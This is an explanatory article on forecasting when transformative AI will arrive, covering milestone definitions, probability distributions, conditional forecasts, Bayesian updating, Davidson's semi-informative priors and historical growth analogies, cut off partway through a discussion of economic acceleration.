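# Forecasting when transformative AI will arrive: setting the probabilities and revising them after new models

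## What is being forecast and how a forecast is written

"AI timelines" are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a far-reaching level of ability or influence, such as doing the work of human experts, carrying out AI research without people, or changing the economy as much as industrialisation did. AI researchers, economists, forecasting platforms and small research organisations publish them, and governments and companies consult them when deciding how long they have to prepare.

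A usable forecast describes the event precisely enough that people could later agree whether it had happened, and assigns probabilities to the years in which it might happen. Headlines usually leave out both and give a single year, so two people who announce "2030" and "2050" may not disagree.

### Reading a distribution over years

Suppose that a forecaster at the end of 2026 has some event in mind and writes down the following probabilities. The numbers are invented.

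| Period | Probability that it happens in this period | Cumulative probability by the end of the period | Hazard rate for the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2032–2036 | 25% | 50% | 33% |
| 2037–2041 | 15% | 65% | 30% |
| 2042–2046 | 10% | 75% | 29% |
| 2047 or later | 15% | 90% | – |
| Never | 10% | – | – |

The cumulative probability is the chance that the event will have happened by a given date. The median is the date at which it reaches 50%, here the end of 2036. The lower and upper quartiles are the dates at which it reaches 25% and 75%, here the ends of 2031 and 2046. The forecaster sees a 50% chance that the event will happen between those two dates.

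The hazard rate is the probability that the event happens in a period, given that it has not happened earlier. If F(t) is the cumulative probability at the end of period t, the hazard is

h(t) = [F(t) − F(t−1)] / [1 − F(t−1)].

The first two periods each hold 25% of the probability, but the hazard rises from 25% to 33% because only 75% of the probability remains when 2032 begins. If the hazard is constant within each period, these figures correspond to about 5.6% and 7.8% a year. A hazard rate is useful for anyone who revises a forecast regularly, because it gives the chance that transformative AI will arrive in the coming year if it has not arrived already.

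The 10% on "never" covers anything that could permanently prevent the event, such as a technical barrier, a permanent ban or a catastrophe that ends the research. If the forecaster instead assumed that the event must happen eventually and spread that 10% over the dates in proportion to their existing probabilities, the median would be a year earlier, at the end of 2035.

A forecast changes as time passes without the event, even if the forecaster learns nothing else. If 2031 ends without the event, the forecaster removes the first row and divides the others by 0.75. The median then moves to early 2041, and the probability of "never" rises to 13%. So if a forecaster's median moves four years later over a five-year period, the forecaster may not have changed their mind.

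Real distributions are often very lopsided. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting nonprofit, released a mathematical model of AI progress. In the accompanying post, *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave a personal distribution for when coding would be automated: 10% by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085. The median is five years after the 10% point, but the 90% point is more than fifty years after the median. (Lifland has since moved to much earlier dates.) In the same post, Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, gave a 6% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would still not exist in 2050. The two forecasters' medians alone would leave out both the long tail and the 6% chance, so AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points on the distribution instead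 of a median. For one set of survey answers, it suggests a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

The median is also easy to confuse with the mode, the single most likely year. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the mode is earlier than the median, sometimes much earlier. The best-known case is the *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025, which described an AI takeoff in 2027. Many readers took that year for its authors' central estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that 2027 was the lead author's mode. Kokotajlo's median for the scenario's main coding milestone was 2028, and Lifland's was 2030.

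### The events, from coding to the whole economy

The Automated Coder is the least demanding of the common targets. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) places it at the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's model uses a stricter definition, in which an Automated Coder running on 5% of the company's computing power must be as productive alone as the company's human coders would be without AI. An AI that makes every engineer ten times faster but cannot complete some step without them would not qualify.

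A Superhuman AI Researcher can do all of AI research, which takes both coding and what the group calls research taste, meaning skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the threshold roughly where a company would rather fire its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The system must also qualify as an Automated Coder, so this milestone cannot come before the Automated Coder milestone.

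Both of those milestones concern work inside AI companies. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, equals or surpasses the leading human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work. Under the AI Futures Project's working definition, a TED-AI with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States. Half of the country's AI computing power must be enough for it to do any tenth of those jobs at once, though it need not do them all simultaneously. The group reserves "superintelligence" for a more capable AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional.

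AGI, in its most common sense, is AI that matches or beats skilled humans at most cognitive work. Read that way it is easier than TED-AI, which has to match the top experts. But "skilled" and "most" leave a lot of room, so each forecast has to fix its own threshold, and the thresholds vary:

- Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the US policy research organisation RAND, use the term for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level.
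- Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a high bar. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.
- The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the word "skilled" and lists tests. Its question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* requires, among other things, that a system reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to catch it out.

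A different approach treats AGI as a score. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks and others to measure AI against ten domains of human cognition, such as reasoning and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with large gaps in long-term memory.

Survey researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is broader still because it includes physical work. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), HLMI exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. An older definition, quoted by Sarma and colleagues, is much easier to satisfy because it requires only AI that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical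 human. Readers should therefore check which definition of HLMI a source uses.

The same survey defines full automation of labor as the point when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

Transformative AI belongs at the end of the list because it is defined by its effect on society rather than by a level of ability. The philanthropist Holden Karnofsky introduced the term in 2016 for AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters often turn this into a number, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. AI might transform the economy while still well short of HLMI, or reach HLMI and go unused for years, so the list is only roughly in order of difficulty.

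### How far the definition moves the date

A forecast can depend heavily on which outcome the question describes. In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, asking some about HLMI and others about full automation of labor. The 1,714 answers on HLMI combined to a 50% chance by 2047, while the 774 answers on full automation of labor combined to a 50% chance by 2116.

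The events themselves don't seem different enough to explain this 69-year gap. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, apart from the few where being human is part of the job. Full automation of labor should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, or hardly later. The survey's wording, that machines "could be built", concerns feasibility, though Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability. The gap more likely arises because researchers think differently about "tasks" and "occupations", a wording effect that survey designers know well.

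Respondents gave much earlier dates for narrower tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the same survey, reports at least a 50% chance by 2028 for several specific tasks, including building a payment-processing website from scratch without help. A reader could therefore truthfully report that AI researchers expected their milestone in 2028, in 2047 or in the next century, so a date means little unless the event is named with it.

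### Capability, deployment and social effect

Some forecasters who share a definition still disagree because they are dating different stages of the same development. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built it and perhaps without outsiders knowing. Deployment follows when widely used products or workflows include the capability. Social transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, security or relations between states are large enough to measure.

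Computer scientists mostly forecast when a capability will exist, while economists mostly forecast its effects. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on the labor market until 2045 could both be right.

How long the stages take is uncertain. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. Software spreads faster than electric motors, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Capable AI might also help with its own deployment. Sarma and colleagues therefore keep the stages separate but warn against assuming that the gaps between them will be as long as they were in the past. This seems right, because a forecaster needs to specify which stage a date refers to and needs separate evidence for the length of the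 gaps.

The stage that matters depends on the decision being made. A government worried about AI-designed weapons has to consider the first system that can design them, even if the developer never releases it. A ministry of education can watch how employment changes and has more time. A few forecasters use other endpoints. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) lists several meanings of "timelines", including the arrival of a capability, its physical effects, the moment when humans drop out of AI research, and a point of no return after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. A median forecast for one of these can't be used as the median for another.

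### What will happen, and what would happen under a condition

An unconditional forecast gives the probability that an event will happen, allowing for any wars, recessions, laws or voluntary pauses that might affect it, while a conditional forecast gives the probability assuming something else is true. Published timelines mix the two, often without making this clear. The 2023 survey, for example, asked respondents to assume that human science would continue without major negative disruption, so its median of 2047 is conditional.

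The AI Futures Project found the same ambiguity in its own work. Its supplementary materials had implied that its dates allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government intervention, while some of the authors were explicitly assuming there would be none. In August 2026 the project decided that its forecasts would from then on be conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. The authors thought this more informative than guessing how likely various degrees of slowdown were.

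There is a good case for that choice. It keeps a technical question apart from a political one, and people who are deciding whether to slow AI down need to know what would happen if they did not. The cost is that readers can easily mistake the result for a prediction. To turn it into one, they have to supply the missing part themselves:

P(event by t) = P(event by t | no slowdown) × P(no slowdown) + P(event by t | slowdown) × P(slowdown).

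Brendan Halstead, one of the authors, gave a 60% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030 under the August condition. Suppose a reader accepts this, thinks a deliberate slowdown is 25% likely, and would put the chance of arrival by that date at 20% if one happened. The unconditional probability is then 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25, or 50%. The 25% and 20% are invented, but anyone who plans around the published figure implicitly assumes some values for them.

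A conditional forecast does not necessarily show what the condition would cause, a problem that Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* raises for conditional questions in general. For example, governments are more likely to agree to a pause if AI is already advancing alarmingly fast, in which case AGI is close. The probability of AGI by 2030 given a pause could therefore be higher than the unconditional probability, even though the pause itself delays AGI. Forecasting the effect of a pause requires comparing how the same world would go with and without it.

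### Revising a forecast and scoring it

Bayes' rule determines how much a probability should change with new evidence. It is easiest to apply with odds. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The forecaster in the invented table gives a 25% probability to arrival by the end of 2031, or odds of 1 to 3. If a new AI system then does something that is twice as probable when transformative AI arrives by that date as when it doesn't, the odds become 2 to 3 and the probability rises to 40%. An observation that is equally probable either way has a Bayes factor of 1, so even an impressive one should not change the forecast.

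A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really believe. A common one, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes 25% and says so expects a score of 0.1875, while one who believes 25% but says 50% expects a worse score of 0.25. Scoring can begin before AGI arrives, because each cumulative probability in a forecast has its own date. At the end of 2031, a judge could score the first row of the invented table whether or not the event had happened, but could learn little about the forecaster's skill from a single result.

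### Forecasts standing in late 2026

The forecasts below were made in different months and use different definitions. The three November entries followed a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, on how fast AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that many premises of the arguments about what comes next are still disputed.

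The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. Because the 2050 date is conditional on that agreement, the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40%, half of 80%, and the unconditional median is in the later 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians from separate questions do not combine exactly.

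| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the author | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | None stated for this figure |
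| Metaculus users, between July and October 2026 | First "weakly general" AI, by the platform's tests | Median September 2027; quartiles September 2026 and November 2029 | None stated |
| Metaculus users, between July and October 2026 | First "general" AI, by harder tests | Median November 2030; quartiles March 2028 and October 2036 | None stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050; quartiles 2039 and 2065 | That it happens before 2100 (80% likely) |
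| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2047 | That it happens before 2100 (80% likely) |

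## Setting a starting probability from base rates

Many of the forecasters in the table above studied AI systems closely before giving a date. A forecaster can also start by asking what probability would make sense to someone who knew only how long people have been trying to build AGI and how often comparable projects succeed. The answer is a prior, a starting probability that the forecaster then revises using other evidence. Priors are usually based on a base rate, which is how often something happens across a set of similar cases (a reference class). AGI has no base rate of its own because nobody has built it, so the forecaster has to use the record of failure so far and the history of other projects.

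### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed that each day is a trial with the same unknown chance p of a sunrise, and that before the first day every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. His answer was (N + 1)/(N + 2).

The same reasoning works for a run of failures. For a given p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Bayes' rule multiplies the flat starting distribution by this quantity, and rescaling the result so that it adds up to 1 gives a density of (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the next trial succeeds is the average value of p under that density:

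∫₀¹ p (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2).

In effect, the forecaster adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and then takes the fraction of successes.

AI research conventionally dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If each year since then counts as a failed trial, there have been 70 by the end of 2026, and the chance of AGI in 2027 is 1/72, or 1.4%. The chance of ten more failures is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81, which cancels to 71/81, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 10/81, or about 12%.

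In 1956, with no failures yet recorded, the rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years, which nobody should have believed. The 91% also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit, because the rule gives the first trial a 50% chance however long it is. If a trial lasts two years instead of one, the chance of success within ten years is 83%, and if it lasts a month, the chance is 99%.

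After a long run of failures, the length of each trial hardly changes the forecast. For the ten years to 2036, monthly trials give 12.5% and ten-year trials give 11.1%. This agreement is not very reassuring. Yearly trials implied only a 1-in-71 chance that 70 years would pass without AGI, so the results agree only because the failures have outweighed a starting belief that was never reasonable. The 12% is also too high as a prior, because only the record of failure lowers it. It doesn't account for how rarely ambitious research projects succeed in their first year.

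### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) kept Laplace's method but replaced the assumptions that cause these problems. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much effort goes into AI each year and that AGI does not yet exist. AGI here means one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

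The forecaster makes four choices:

- **The start date.** Failures before this date say little about the chance of success after it. The usual choice is 1956.
- **The trial.** This can be a calendar year, or a fixed percentage increase in research effort or computation.
- **The first-trial probability, f.** This is the chance that the first trial succeeds, and it expresses how hard the project looked before anyone tried. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
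- **The number of virtual successes, v.** This controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. In Laplace's rule it is 1.

After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(1/f + n/v). With one virtual success, multiplying out the failures as before gives the chance of success within the next m trials:

P = m / (1/f − 1 + n + m).

Under the formula, choosing f also amounts to choosing a median waiting time, which is easier to interpret. If f is 1/300, the chance of success reaches 50% after 299 trials. The table applies the formula to calendar years, starting in 1956 and assuming no AGI by the end of 2026.

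| First-trial probability | AGI in 2027 | AGI by the end of 2036 | AGI by the end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 6.5% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 2.6% | 17% |
| 1/100 | 0.59% | 5.6% | 30% |
| 1/50 | 0.83% | 7.8% | 38% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12% | 51% |

For 2036, the second row is 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or about 2.6%. This low probability comes mainly from f, because the 70 failures lower the yearly chance only from 0.33% to 0.27%. The formula therefore gives little support to the argument that AGI must be far off because researchers have failed to build it for so long. A forecaster who wants a figure below 1% for 2036 has to believe that, when the field began, AGI looked likely to take about a thousand years.

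The start date and the number of virtual successes matter less, at least when f is small. For f = 1/300, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raised Davidson's 2021 estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%, and using half a virtual success lowered it to 3.6%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have always tried to automate their work, gives 0.2% if every ancient year counts as a full trial. Because technology advanced far more slowly then, Davidson also weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress. The seven thousand years before the Dartmouth workshop then counted as between 139 and 220 trials, and the estimate rose to about 3%.

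### Gott's argument from elapsed time

As f approaches 1, the formula becomes m/(n + m), which the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived differently in 1993. Gott assumed that an observer has no reason to be at a special point in the lifetime of what they observe, so the fraction already past is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If n years have passed, the thing ends within m more years only if that fraction is above n/(n + m), and the chance of this is m/(n + m).

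His best-known example is the Berlin Wall, which he visited in 1969, eight years after it went up. The argument gave a 50% chance that it would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and the Wall fell after 20. Applied to the period without AGI, which has lasted 70 years, the argument gives a 12.5% chance that it ends by 2036 and a 50% chance that it ends by 2096. It also gives a 50% chance that the period lasts between 23 and 210 more years.

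The main objection is that people nearly always know more than the elapsed time. In Davidson's example, someone sees a building that has stood for a month and guesses that it will stand for another month. This is a silly guess because most buildings last far longer. The argument works better once something has gone on for much longer than anyone expected, because the elapsed time then outweighs the starting belief. With f at 1/300, seventy years of AI research is far too short for that.

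The assumption that people ask about AGI at a random moment is also doubtful. If the number of people asking has grown exponentially, about half of them will ask during the last doubling before AGI arrives, however long the search takes. That would imply an earlier date than Gott's formula gives, but it depends on an assumption about who counts as an observer, which the formula can't settle.

### Choosing a reference class

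The probability now depends on f, which Davidson chose using four reference classes. The last column below gives the formula's result for each value of f, again for the ten years to the end of 2036.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability | AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build | Eleven successes, with a median completion time of 75 years | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a conservative reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Above 0.3%; 2.6% or 7.8% |
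| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten under way, few of them likely to arrive in a single decade | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | Below 5.6%, or below 2.6% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two cases assumed in all of history | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About a 1-in-170 chance per year that an open conjecture is solved | About 1/170 | 4.0% |

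A forecaster can set f by judging how likely a serious scientific field is to reach a central goal within a given time. A 25% chance within 100 years gives an f of 1/300, and a 50% chance within 50 years gives 1/50. Davidson settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of about 1/300.

Davidson acknowledges that these classes are weak evidence. The list of eleven ambitious technologies leaves out the fields that failed, although the conservative estimate tries to allow for this. The class of transformative technologies contains two cases at most, and it is unclear whether any earlier technology is a fair comparison for AGI. AI Impacts' figures on conjectures are the best data for any of the four classes, but proving a theorem is probably the least like building AGI.

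This is the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, each with its own frequency, and nothing about the event determines which one to use. Davidson's reviewers suggested several others, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, hard business problems, and the time between first imagining a technology and building it, as with computers from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing. Davidson thinks a reasonable person could choose an f at least three times higher or lower. The probability for 2036 changes by a factor of six as f goes from 1/1000 to 1/100.

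The method also distinguishes poorly between milestones. Judgments this rough would hardly change if the definition of AGI became slightly easier or harder to meet. A forecaster would struggle to justify different values of f for AI that matches skilled professionals and AI that matches the top experts, even though the second must be harder to build.

### Counting researchers or computation

Treating each calendar year as one trial ignores how many people are working on the problem, so Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. If every researcher-year counted equally instead, exponential growth in the field would put most of the probability within a period of about twenty years, which would be far too confident. The percentage definition follows from a standard economic model in which each 1% increase in accumulated research raises the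 level of technology by a fixed percentage, together with the assumption that each such rise is equally likely to produce AGI.

To keep the new f consistent with the old one, Davidson chose it so that the two versions would agree if AI research had grown at 4.3% a year, the average for American research and development from 1930 to 2014. But the number of AI papers had grown at about 11% a year. At that rate, each calendar year contains about 2.5 times as many trials as it would at 4.3%, which raised the central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%. The same adjustment to the worked example, with f still at 1/300 per calendar year, raises the estimate from 2.6% to about 5%.

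For computation, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop any AI system so far. Defining trials this way requires an exchange rate between computation and research. An OpenAI study found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Accumulated research roughly doubled over the same period, so Davidson's central assumption was that five doublings of computation count as one doubling of research.

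The compute version also needs a forecast of future spending. Davidson tried two figures for the most expensive training run by 2036, $100 million and $100 billion. With f equivalent to 1/300 a year, these gave probabilities of about 7% and 12%. The $100 million figure was meant to be cautious, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that. Davidson's central estimate for the compute version was higher, at 15%, partly because he also gave weight to estimates of the computation in brains and in evolution, and to a much later start date.

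In the compute version, recent growth in training computation slightly lowers the probability of AGI, while future growth raises it. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest training run at the end of 2026 uses a thousand times as much computation as GPT-3, the largest of 2020, and that the next ten years bring another thousandfold increase. On Davidson's central assumptions, each thousandfold increase counts as about 33 calendar years of trials, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.9%. Without the increase since 2020 it would have been 6.2%, because that increase adds only failed trials. A millionfold increase over the next ten years would give about 11%. No increase at all would give zero, because a trial happens only when someone breaks the record for computation. Zero is plainly wrong, which is a good reason not to rely on the compute version alone.

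### Weighting the versions

Davidson combined the versions by weighting each one, then updating the weights to account for the failure to build AGI by 2020. If that failure had a 50% chance under one version and a 25% chance under another, equal starting weights become 67% and 33%. The possibility that AGI is impossible has its own weight, which rises with every failure.

| | Low | Central | High |
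|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start date | 1956 | 85% on 1956, 15% later | 20% on 1956, 80% later |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
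| **AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

The weights come from intuition, as Davidson says. The figures for 2100 also depend on crude guesses about how research and computation will grow after 2036.

The often-quoted 8% is out of date as a prior for 2036 because it assumes only that AGI did not exist at the end of 2020. Davidson also calculated the estimate on the assumption that AGI had still not arrived by the end of 2025, and the central figure fell to 4.6%. The lower figure still uses the 2021 growth forecasts.

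### Objections and replies

Many readers object that a constant chance of success is unrealistic, because AGI needs a series of advances that build on each other and so could hardly have arrived in 1957. In a reply to the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, Davidson accepts this but argues that it makes little difference to a forecast for 2036. In one test, he assumed that AGI required several independent achievements and held fixed the chance of completing all of them within a century. With f equivalent to 1/300, the estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% for two achievements and 6.9% for a hundred, because probability moved from the early years to later ones.

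That reply works only if the forecaster has no idea how many achievements remain. If three independent ones were still missing after 64 years, even Laplace's rule, which gives relatively high estimates, would put the chance of completing them all by 2036 below 1%. A sceptic who can name the missing achievements, and show that progress on one is not evidence of progress on the others, therefore has a good argument for a much lower probability. But that argument depends on details of AI research, which forecasters deliberately leave out of the prior.

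Another academic reviewer objected to using a single probability because it hides how little anyone knows. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get 50%, yet a cautious person might bet on them differently. The reviewer preferred a weighted set of probability distributions and a decision rule that limits how much people would regret being wrong. The reviewer also doubted that the report had covered everything that could change the odds, such as a government hostile to AI research.

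Davidson agreed that unknown factors were probably missing and that the choice of decision rule can matter, and gave an example. Suppose that investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. AGI is far away under four of five equally weighted distributions. The expected value of investing is then 0.6, so someone maximising expected value would not invest. But investing when AGI is far away loses 1, and not investing when it is near loses 2, so someone minimising their worst possible regret would invest. Davidson defended the report on the grounds that it was meant to do the simplest version first, and that comparing decision rules would require a model of the available actions and their payoffs. This is fair, but anyone using the 8% to make a decision should also look at the range from 1% to 18%.

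The economist Robin Hanson criticized the report's presentation in his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers that scatter them and force readers to dig. The final report opens with a table of its main inputs and comes with a tool in which readers can enter their own.

The first-trial probability, f, also fixes the median waiting time, so a forecaster can choose that median directly instead of imagining a decisive experiment in 1956. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide that the research group Epoch AI published in 2022, called f useless because a "first trial" has no clear meaning. That is true if the term is taken literally, but choosing the median avoids the problem. The main weakness is that people have very little evidence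 for choosing either f or the median.

### Using the prior alongside direct evidence

The prior leaves out evidence about what AI systems can do. Davidson recommends relying on it less as direct evidence becomes more informative, and compares the extreme case to forecasting an iPhone's release after Apple has announced the date. In 2021 Davidson thought that direct evidence should lower the probability for the next few years, because AI was far from being able to run a company or conduct scientific research. By late 2026 METR was reporting on how much AI sped up research at Anthropic, so such evidence is now more likely to raise the probability. Base rates have become a minor part of the field. The 2026 review of forecasting methods by Sarma and colleagues has sections on surveys, prediction markets, computing power and trends, but none on base rates.

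A prior still helps show how strong the other evidence has to be. In the worked example, the odds against AGI by 2036 are (1/f − 1 + n) to m. For f = 1/300 they are 369 to 10, so a forecaster who now gives arrival by 2036 a 50% chance is treating everything learned about AI systems as evidence with a Bayes factor of about 37. The factor is about 17 for f = 1/100 and about 107 for f = 1/1000. These factors are large, but not absurd for evidence about what AI can already do.

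The choice of prior matters even when the evidence is strong. If the direct evidence has a Bayes factor of 100, the probability of AGI by 2036 becomes 48% for f = 1/1000, 73% for f = 1/300 and 86% for f = 1/100. Two people who agree about every capability result could therefore differ by almost 40 percentage points because they chose different values of f.

The direct evidence also has to be something the prior doesn't already include. A forecaster who counts trials in units of computation has already used the expected growth of computing power to set the prior. Using that growth as another reason to expect AGI soon would count it twice.

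## Judging comparisons with earlier technologies

Forecasters often compare AI with the industrial revolution, the atomic bomb or the electrification of factories. Depending on the comparison they choose, they might conclude that the world economy could soon double every few weeks, or that companies could take decades to make good use of AI. They therefore need a way to judge how much to rely on an analogy.

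To get a probability from an analogy, a forecaster has to say exactly how AI resembles the earlier technology. "AI is like electricity" could mean that AI has many uses, that it needs costly infrastructure or that businesses will take decades to reorganise around it, and only the last of these bears directly on dates. The forecaster also needs a mechanism that explains the earlier outcome and would work the same way for AI. Finally, the forecaster has to choose historical cases without regard to how they turned out, because a list of inventions that arrived suddenly can't be used to estimate how often inventions arrive suddenly.

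### Acceleration over thousands of years

Because transformative AI would change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, some forecasters look at how world economic growth sped up in the past. By the usual estimates, gross world product (the world's total economic output) first grew faster than 0.03% a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3% in about 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900.

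Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes the history of world output as a series of steady growth rates, each far higher than the one before. Hanson used 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BCE, and his preferred model has three of these growth "modes".

| Growth mode | Time for output to double | When the mode became dominant |
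|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Output doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If the next mode of growth brings a similar speedup, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

The date is much less clear. If industry lasts for as many doublings of its own output as hunting or farming did, the next mode begins in 2067 or 2075. If Hanson instead counts how far each mode raised output above what the earlier modes would have produced, the dates are 1976 and 1996. A four-mode model, which fits the data almost as well, gives 1963, 2032 and 2066.

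All these dates rest on two or three transitions. When Hanson fitted the preferred model to data that stopped at 1900, the date for industry's dominance moved from 2020 to about 2060. He concluded that the method predicts growth rates better than timing. But growth has since been slower than the model implies. It implies about 5% a year between 2000 and 2019, enough for output to double in 13 or 14 years, but doubling took 19.

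The same history can also look like one continuous acceleration. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a model in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. Without the random shocks that Roodman added, such a model has the form

(1/Y) dY/dt = aYᵇ, which gives Y = [ab(T − t)]^(−1/b),

where Y is world output and a and b are constants. If b is zero, growth is exponential. If b is positive, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period and output becomes infinite at date T.

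Roodman's median for T, the year when output becomes infinite in the model, is 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. Since infinite output is impossible, Roodman takes the result as a sign that the economy is unstable and might explode or collapse. In one simulation with exhaustible natural resources, the economy did both in quick succession.

The ancient data are very rough. The starting figure for 10,000 BCE is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. The modern data are better, but they fit the model badly. World output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of what the model predicted from earlier data, while growth since 1990 has been slower than predicted. The smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of 8% to 9% in 2026, compared with a usual rate of about 3%.

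An earlier forecast of this kind soon proved wrong. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and announced, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, offers an explanation of why the acceleration stopped. For most of history, better ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Roodman illustrates how powerful this loop can be with an economy that starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If all four inputs double, output quadruples, because twice as many workers and machines are each twice as productive. If the economy then invests four times as much, the inputs triple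 and output rises ninefold, to 36.

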